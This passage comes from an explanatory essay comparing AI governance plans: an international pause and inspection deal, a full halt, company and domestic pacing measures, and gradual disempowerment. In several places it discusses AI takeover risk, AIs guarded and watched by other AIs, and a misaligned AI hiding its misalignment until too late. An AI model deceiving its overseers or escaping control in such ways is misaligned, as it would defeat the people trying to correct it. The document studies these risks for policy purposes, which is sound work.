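Once both countries know where the chips are, they pause all new training. Inspectors fit the data centres with equipment that lets the chips run finished models for customers but would reveal any attempt to train new ones. Kokotajlo expects the first round of equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready, so somebody would have to start work by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029.

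In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030, when the governments are confident that they can stop anyone stealing the models. Larsen says this date is not essential, because the governments could stay paused until they were confident. The plan does require them to eventually agree on whether theft is possible.

AI companies then have to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, a policy the team calls total research transparency. Customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. A government that dislikes a foreign company's method can object and try to get it banned. The companies do not publish their best models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), because a hidden project could build on them and terrorists could strip out the safeguards.

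Because Plan A makes methods public and limits the pace, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the front-runners. Each government regulates its own companies, and the permitted level of capability rises everywhere at the same time. Kokotajlo compares the result to food with an ingredient label, where buyers can choose between similar products and see what is in them. The team intends this to prevent a monopoly like the one in *AI 2027*, where a committee ended up in charge because it controlled the only aligned superintelligence.

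In the mid-2030s the governments pause at TED-AI. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, with AIs from other companies and countries watching them, and put them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years. Around 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

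This would still feel fast to most people living through it. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033.

### Data centres built to be destroyed

The slowdown creates a danger because the world keeps making chips throughout it. Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, calls these chips "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, companies and governments would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and the race would be over much sooner.

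The team's solution is for each country to build its new data centres where the other can reach them. China builds in Canada, and America builds in Mongolia. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces advance on the Chinese sites, and China destroys its own machines rather than lose them. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Rodriguez and Cox add that each side might also hold a kill switch for the other's machines. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. The aim is to return everyone to roughly where they stood before the deal without starting a war.

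According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), Larsen thinks it is wise to build all this only if faster progress brings large benefits, inspection works, and the destruction would really happen. Larsen would like somebody to work out a version of the plan that limits chips instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

### The case for stopping altogether

Supporters of Plan S prefer not to build the billion AIs. The most developed version of the plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until someone worked out how to proceed safely, which might take decades.

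The proposal acknowledges that the world would go without useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. The treaty could also help authoritarian governments, though probably less than the present course does. Its backers accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They don't expect anyone to sign soon, and the proposal includes smaller steps that lead up to the full agreement.

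Plan S has an obvious advantage if one doubts that people could control AIs as good as the best human experts. One of Mowshowitz's readers predicted that under Plan A such AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years. The team member asked who could build it while inspectors were watching all the research. The reader replied that "a million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event" under any regulations. Inspection is a good answer to the fear of a secret laboratory, but the reader was worried about the AIs themselves. To control them, Plan A relies on guards and monitoring that nobody has tried against anything so capable.

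The AI Futures Project's main argument against Plan S is that treaties do not last. Alexander cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. If a halt collapsed after twenty years in which nobody had learned much about alignment, the race would start again, perhaps between countries on worse terms with each other. By then, better chips and methods would also have made dangerous AI cheaper to train and easier to hide. The team thinks even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

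By the team's own estimates, Plan A might not last much longer. The choice between the plans depends on whether more capable AIs would help enough with safety, early in the deal, to justify the risk of building them. If so, Plan A makes better use of a treaty that may not last. If not, or if the treaty is likely to hold, Plan S is better, as the team says.

The versions of Plan S that the team likes best would stop first, spend several years working out what to do, and then resume. They are hard to distinguish from Plan A with a longer pause at the start. Both plans require governments to count chips and train inspectors, so a president in 2029 could begin before choosing between them, though the choice might still be bitter later. In the September 2026 discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant called handing control to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably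 abhorrent" and argued that political momentum now favoured Plan S.

### The odds

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that the team gives a signed deal about a 48 percent chance of breaking down or being badly weakened in its first decade. Together, these figures imply a 1.5 to 8 percent chance that governments make the deal and keep it largely intact for a decade. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", which is a looser target.

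Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the 48 percent. He thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so if nearly half of all deals fail and the race then resumes on similar terms, the failed deals alone would bring the risk to about a quarter. Perhaps he expects even an impaired deal to prevent catastrophe, or expects alignment research to have made enough progress by then. Or the 15 percent may apply only to a Plan A that survives.

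The team recommends Plan A because it thinks everything else is worse, and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe is far better than one above 50 percent. The plan's low chance of adoption also depends partly on how many people ask for it. Alexander recalls Kokotajlo saying that Plan A is meant as a floor. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to deregulate in order to beat China, voters can ask where that leads and whether it ends as well as Plan A does. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready.

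These are decent reasons to write the plan down. Whether to campaign for it depends on what else the same effort could achieve. Some of the preparation, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and developing inspection equipment, is useful under almost any plan. Kokotajlo now favours a more modest first step, in which America regulates its own companies before inviting China to do the same.

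### Friedman's objection

Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter, thinks the scenario treats a system that people could monitor as if they would also agree to it. He objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. In the scenario, an alarmed president quickly takes command of AI companies, chips and data centres, although in reality private companies own most of these, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman argues that the scenario gives the American government China's power to direct industry and assumes that China would accept outside auditors as readily as America would.

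Some of this criticism is unfair. The team says openly that it assumes America's good judgement, just as engineers who test a bridge design assume that somebody will build the bridge. But that assumption has to hold through at least two more presidential elections between the deal and 2040, whose winners also have to make only good choices. The team's 48 percent figure shows that it takes failure seriously, but its main story follows a deal that survives.

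Friedman's argument about bargaining is harder to answer because it applies even to a wise president. The United States and China may both fear AI, but they still have to settle who stays ahead. China would like the deal because it would get American research and time to catch up, but the United States would refuse those terms. If the deal preserved America's lead instead, China would see it as containment. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip supply, would also have demands, as would Canada and Mongolia.

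Mowshowitz, who wants people to take Plan A seriously but doesn't endorse it, agrees that acceptable terms will be hard to find. But he points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until the day they were signed, and that America and China would both have a great deal to gain. Kokotajlo cites two precedents. When the nuclear powers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, America restrained itself although it was ahead, and although bombs are far less likely than AIs to turn on the country that built them. During the Second World War, America and the Soviet Union planned a war together while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials in constant contact, as wartime allies would be, rather than diplomats who sign a treaty and go home.

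The wartime alliance shows that rivals who distrust each other can work together closely. But it formed after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, when the threat was already obvious to Moscow. Kokotajlo himself argues that a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it was too late to fix. Governments would then have to form an alliance before they could see the threat.

Friedman would start with small steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for the most dangerous capabilities and limited visits to civilian data centres, and would treat Plan A as a distant goal. Countries usually build trust this way, but it takes many years, so the approach suits someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away much better than someone who expects it in 2030.

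### Half of a deal

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) approves of the plan's openness about research. Its main complaint is that the scenario explains in detail how each country could watch and destroy the other's computers, but hardly explains how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. It asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a training method is banned if most nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

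Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. No instrument can show whether an AI is dangerous, and experts disagree. Either side might therefore suspect the other of wanting to trigger the destruction for some unrelated reason. China might trigger it, for example, if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Friedman adds that the data centres would be tempting targets in a false alarm, since neither side could count on its own data centres surviving a first strike.

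A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. The member added that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement on the present. That may be true once the deal exists, but the critic's point was that officials in Washington and Beijing would hesitate to sign it, because they would be trading a vague risk from AI for a definite one from each other.

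The critic also doubts that China would feel it was losing. America's best models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The team member conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. America would then have more reason to want one. But both countries must want the deal at the same time, so a change in the lead may only change which one needs persuading.

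The last objection is that Plan A threatens privacy, because almost all AI would run in data centres that governments can monitor, at a time when people use AI for nearly everything. The plan allows some use under a firm promise that nobody keeps the data, but caps this at the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use with no such promise. The team member argued that Plans B, C and D would be even worse for privacy, because fewer companies would have the best AI and the public would know less about it, but accepted that Plan S might be better. The team member also offered to allow much more private use and to drop the ban on publishing model weights, and said that Plan A would still work. Dropping the ban is a large concession, because the team had wanted to keep the weights secret partly to stop hidden projects from using them.

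## The view that time can be bought at home or spent from a lead

Plan A needs China's signature, but there are two ways to gain time without it. A company that is ahead can keep its lead until its AI is almost too powerful to control, then stop development and use the time for alignment research. Or the American government can slow down every American company by law. Many people who favour one of these approaches would also like a treaty, but they don't want to depend on getting one.

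### Saving the lead for the end

Scott Alexander defended the first approach in an October 2026 essay, "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". It advises people who work at an AI company they think is being reckless with the world to quit at once and tell governments and the press why. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander worries that too many people are insisting on this too loudly, though he still supports campaigning for a global pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to critics in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves.

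He also wants to keep a version of Plan C available. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the more careful companies go as fast as they can and build a very dangerous AI well before anyone else. They then work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals catch up.

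The main attraction of waiting is that a month of research late in the race achieves more than a month early on. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 25, a one-month pause allows about two years' worth of alignment work. Researchers would also study the system that worries them rather than a weaker predecessor. But this estimate assumes that AI speeds up alignment research as much as other research, and that people can trust the results.

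The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*) thinks that Anthropic, which makes Claude, is already following this plan. In CA23's view, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then use up its lead on alignment, complete the intelligence explosion, and gamble on a decisive act to end the danger. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that it is one of very few plans anyone has worked out to the end.

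In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company wants a "race to the top", in which it adopts good safety practices and its rivals have to match them to attract staff and customers. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the strategy works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

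### What a short lead can pay for

CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead, which may not be enough even with very fast AI researchers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo says he expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. He also expects some safety measures to take time themselves. He thinks all this will probably take more than a year; a company with a three-week lead would have time for only one short halt.

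The company would also have to know when the last possible moment to stop was. A rival that keeps its best models in-house, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, gives little warning. The company could wait too long and lose its lead before using it, or stop too early, while its AIs are still less useful for research.

Buterin objects more basically that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering talk of some American technology entrepreneurs. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He thinks Alexander has abandoned his own earlier moral ideas, which favoured cooperation among large groups. Even if Buterin is right about the resemblance, it may still matter whether the winner would really stop. But outsiders have no good way to check that beforehand, and every company can tell itself that it is the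 careful one. Mowshowitz adds that a company that advances AI capabilities to gain a lead shortens the time everybody has left.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander is arguing against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes the version he prefers, in which a company stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff to alignment or products. If no other company follows, it starts training again. The company can define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which makes it much easier to arrange than a joint one.

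Irving also disputes that it is easier to get a company to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep that promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

Irving's version seems to avoid the objection that pausing wastes the whole lead. Still, a company only three weeks ahead could lose first place during even a short trial. A law would reduce this problem by making all its American competitors wait too.

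### Two statements on one day

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it might be better to start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

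His second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release and could also stop a company from training a model or using it in-house. This last power would close the gap that shuts out Britain's AI safety institute in *AI 2027*.

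The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that AI has helped with AI research for years, mostly in mundane ways. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each AI builds its successor without any human understanding how. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The fifth principle is pacing in general, which Amodei prefers to do by blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

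Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that it is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent that morning, so investors do not seem to have expected the restraint to cost much.

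The reasoning behind the 14 days is sound enough, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the number absurdly small. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop the car. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, reads this as a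 fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that rises only after a company meets a real test can still hold the company back. But the limits would do little if the test were easy or the assessor lenient.

### Measuring how capable a model is

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed setting limits on capability in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, averaged as a geometric mean, has a perplexity of 10. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Under his proposal, companies would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

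Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. He quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

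Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thinks loss works better as a research tool than as a legal limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave well, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

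This is a strong objection to using perplexity by itself. Amodei's waiting period also requires someone to judge which new models are "significantly" more capable than the old ones.

### Capping the computing power for research

The AI Futures Project prefers limiting the inputs to AI research to arguing about its outputs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the disclosures. Companies would then have to shift most of the computing power they use for improving capabilities into other work, such as serving customers and safety research.

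In one example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research, 19 percent on customers and 4 percent on other research. The policy would cut capabilities research to 19 percent and raise the share for customers to 51 percent and for other research to 11 percent. The company would have more to sell, which may make the policy easier to accept than a pause. Kokotajlo has suggested a similar split, with 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research.

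A cap also spares regulators from judging whether each model is safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputed decisions to be unavoidable because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks properly. An auditor counting chip-hours has an easier job, though someone still has to decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

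Under either policy, a company could cheat by doing the forbidden research on chips that nobody is monitoring. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period needs the same audits as a cap. According to the supplements to Dean and Larsen's original version of the proposal, the basic auditing method would not stand up to companies trying hard to get round it, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent.

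### How much time each measure buys

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up to estimate what Anthropic's proposals would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
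| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to SAR, about 4 weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI; for a 60-day wait, 126 days to superintelligence |
| Capabilities research capped at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

A wait delays a company less than one might expect, because its researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company starts with an AI that doubles the speed of its research. Each new model takes a year's worth of ordinary research to build and doubles the speed again. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the delays arise.

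The first new model takes six months to build with or without a wait. Without one, the company immediately uses it to build the second in three months, at four times the ordinary speed. With a two-month wait, the company continues at double speed for those two months and gets four months' worth of work done. The remaining eight months' worth takes two more months at four times the ordinary speed. The two-month wait therefore makes the second model take four months instead of three.

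| Model | Month finished, no wait | Month finished, half-month wait | Month finished, two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 14 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15 |

Each wait causes a delay equal to its length times (1 − old speed ÷ new speed), as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. The wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up, and TED-AI is delayed more than SAR because it comes later. With the longer wait, the company eventually finishes new models before it is allowed to use the previous ones, so each further model adds a little less delay.

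The wait also puts more time between models near the end of the process. In the example, the fifth model arrives about 11 days after the fourth with no wait, and a month after it with a two-month wait. People then have more time to examine each model when they most need it, even though the total delay is only a few months.

A late pretraining run is a one-time delay, and researchers keep improving their methods while they wait. By the same formula, a loss of two or three days out of six weeks corresponds to a postponed model that would make research only about 6 percent faster. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay.

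A cap on computing power slows research from the first day, whether or not a new model has just arrived. Cutting the share for capabilities research from 64 percent to 15 leaves it with about a quarter of the computing power it had. Larsen earlier estimated that ten times less computing power makes runaway progress six times slower. If the same relationship holds, progress would be about three times slower with a quarter of the computing power, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken six months would take a year and a half. This fits the estimated delay of a year, which is rough and depends on where the company starts.

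Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps to lags but think the choice is close. They would ideally have both, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect over the long run.

All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check on his, since they come from the same model. If each new AI model is only slightly better at research than the last, a waiting period will delay almost nothing, but there would also be much less of a runaway process to slow down.

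Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. A regulator could make up some of the difference by using its power to lengthen the wait. Larsen and Dean say of their own proposal that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

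### Slowing down with China close behind

A law that slows every American company reduces America's lead over China, which is longer than any one company's lead over its nearest competitor. If America's lead is eight months and China's pace doesn't change, a waiting period that delays American companies by five months would leave America three months ahead, while a cap that delays them by a year would put it four months behind. A gradual slowdown reduces the lead as much as a sudden one if the total delay is the same.

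But China's pace depends partly on America's. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they can steal American methods and models. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect a slowdown in America to slow China as well. Kokotajlo goes further and says Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. This is a good reason to think a domestic slowdown would shorten America's lead by less than the length of the slowdown. The effect should weaken as China catches up, however, because Chinese companies will have less to copy.

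In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American lead that matters most is its roughly ninefold advantage in computing power for AI. As AI improves, more computing power means more AI researchers running more experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. A country with this advantage could let its rival come closer in research and still pull ahead later.

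Parrack also considers the risks that export controls could fail, or that China could pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. A strict cap would make the second problem worse. If American companies cut capabilities research from 64 percent of their computing power to 15 percent and China did not, their advantage in computing power for research would shrink from nine to one to about two to one. If four American companies split their share equally, each would have about half as much as a pooled Chinese project. But the American companies would still own the rest of their chips and could return them to research if China came too close.

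Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether any of this is enough. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Lifland notes that the second essay contains little about international coordination, and interprets Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

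Lifland thinks a slowdown would need to last many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A cap, a longer waiting period and America's surplus of chips might together provide enough time if alignment takes an extra year or two, but not if it takes a decade. Even one extra year is longer than an eight-month lead, so the domestic route works only if China slows down too or American computing power makes up the difference.

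## Views that deny a single decisive moment

Most people who look for a window for intervention assume that someone, such as a committee, two governments or Congress, must act by a certain time. Some researchers doubt that any one moment matters so much. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues think people could lose control of their own societies without a takeover or a vote. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to have many chances to respond.

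### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Factories need workers and armies need soldiers, so even a government that cares little about its citizens has to keep most of them alive and willing to cooperate. People easily overlook this protection because it has always been there.

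People could lose their economic role gradually, with no single decisive moment. If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Managers would therefore replace workers, and later let AI decide what to make and where to invest. Each step would make sense to the manager who took it, but wages would become a smaller part of the economy, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary households want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst outcome of this process, in which people without paid work cannot afford the basics of survival.

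A government that can tax AI companies needs less tax revenue from its citizens' wages, as is already true of some oil-rich governments. It can also use AI to staff its ministries and police its streets. Elections may continue, but the government has less reason to give way when people protest. If workers do only a twentieth of a country's work, a general strike is a minor nuisance and no longer brings the country to a stop.

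Culture changes too. Ideas used to spread only when people passed them on. Once AI writes much of the news and entertainment and is many people's closest companion, an idea can spread because it exploits human weaknesses, whether or not it benefits anyone.

These changes reinforce one another. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying, a government that depends on those companies for revenue has reason to listen, and people who get their news from AI may see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

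80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* explains that people could lose power, and even die out, even if developers succeeded in preventing AI from scheming against them. The committee in *AI 2027* could therefore vote to slow down, get aligned AI and still leave most people without any influence.

People could still own shares or receive an income from the state. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* would certainly deal with the poverty, but its recipients would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The argument assumes that people who stop being economically useful eventually lose their political rights, which is open to doubt. Democracies treat pensioners rather well, even though they do little paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and AIs would not have that reason to be generous.

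### A window without a date

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the window for a measure stays open as long as the people who want it have enough influence to get it. Workers who can still strike might win a tax on AI profits or a law that only a human judge may send someone to prison. Their grandchildren might want the same measures more but have no way to get them, so the best time to act may come before most people see a problem.

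Windows for intervention would also close at different times in different areas, since AI might take over most office work long before it runs the courts. Kulveit and colleagues would like researchers to measure how much influence people still have in each area. Researchers could track, for example, the share of income that goes to workers or how many official decisions people really make themselves. But nobody knows at what level the decline becomes irreversible, so these measurements could provide warning but couldn't show how long people have left to act.

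Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it down. Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People may even react before AI has done them much harm. In a bank run, customers withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail, and the withdrawals make it fail. Jedlička expects something similar with AI, and uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological one.

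This objection is strong for the early part of the story, while people can still bring a country to a halt, but weaker later on. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind countries that don't, the same competitive pressure that makes companies replace their staff. Still, if Jedlička is right, there will be decision points, such as an election fought over automation, but nobody will be able to predict their timing from a chart of AI progress.

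### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, argues that people will adopt AI, regulate it and get used to it much as they did with electricity and the internet. The two computer scientists count these as normal technologies too, so the title does not mean that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts with the delay between an invention and its effects. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the stages. A laboratory invents a method, such as the large language model, and a company turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then have to try the product and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to take decades where mistakes could do serious harm, because organisations and regulators change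 slowly. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell writes that nobody can speed up this kind of change by buying more chips from Nvidia. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model's exam results are a poor guide to its usefulness at work.

Even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, the dangerous steps in *AI 2027* take place inside the company that makes the AI. OpenBrain can hand its research to a new model on the day the model is ready, without having to persuade an outside customer. Slow adoption elsewhere would then make things worse, because the public would know little about what the company had built. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that research itself will stay slow, and it would have to rest on evidence other than the history of electricity.

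In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But she argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

The next premise is that people will stay in charge. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which much of people's work consists of directing advanced AI and checking what it does, and it dismisses superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But someone could agree that intelligence has no single scale and still worry about an AI that beats the best people at both hacking and military planning.

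Gradual disempowerment is the harder problem for this premise. If an AI makes a thousand good decisions a day, its supervisors will soon approve them without reading them, and a company that insists on reading them all will fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company whose unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes will fall behind too. That is true of mistakes that show up quickly, such as wrong invoices, but the supervisors' slow loss of influence over the company would not appear in its accounts.

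Narayanan and Kapoor also think that accidents, misuse and misalignment call for defences at the point where AI could do harm. Filtering fraudulent emails, for instance, is easier than building a capable model that can't write them. This approach suits harms that happen often and leave people able to learn from them, but it is much less suited to an engineered pandemic. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts most of the comparison with earlier technologies but still sees AI as "carrying singularity-class tail risks". Institutions were able to adapt to the printing press over decades because it posed no risk of human extinction.

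Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control. They argue that if a government allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, those companies would gain great power and hackers would have a few obvious targets. If AI then turned out to be a normal technology, the government would have created these risks unnecessarily. They compare their position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have usefully thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

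This is a good argument against the most drastic measures. But if AI turns out not to be normal, a government that relied on resilience alone will have lost the years it needed to prepare a treaty. Oliviahelens thinks the two may have the right policies for the wrong reasons, because it is AI's not being normal that means the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. So a politician could adopt much of the programme without believing the forecast behind it.

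Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that writers about AGI treat it as a magic solvent for human institutions. That complaint applies better to *AI 2027*, in which Congress and the courts hardly matter, than to *AI 2040*, in which governments play the main role.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

A government that can't tell which of these forecasts is right might look for policies that would help under any of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has tried to find such policies. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) first wrote five scenarios for CFG, each with two endings.

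The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, according to the Centre for Future Generations' account of the method. These included whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster and whether the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. It considered giving each story a probability but decided not to.

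| Scenario | What happens | The two endings | One decision that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and AI spreads gradually | A modest, useful technology; or a wave of automated hacking | A company publishes the weights of a powerful model (late 2027) |
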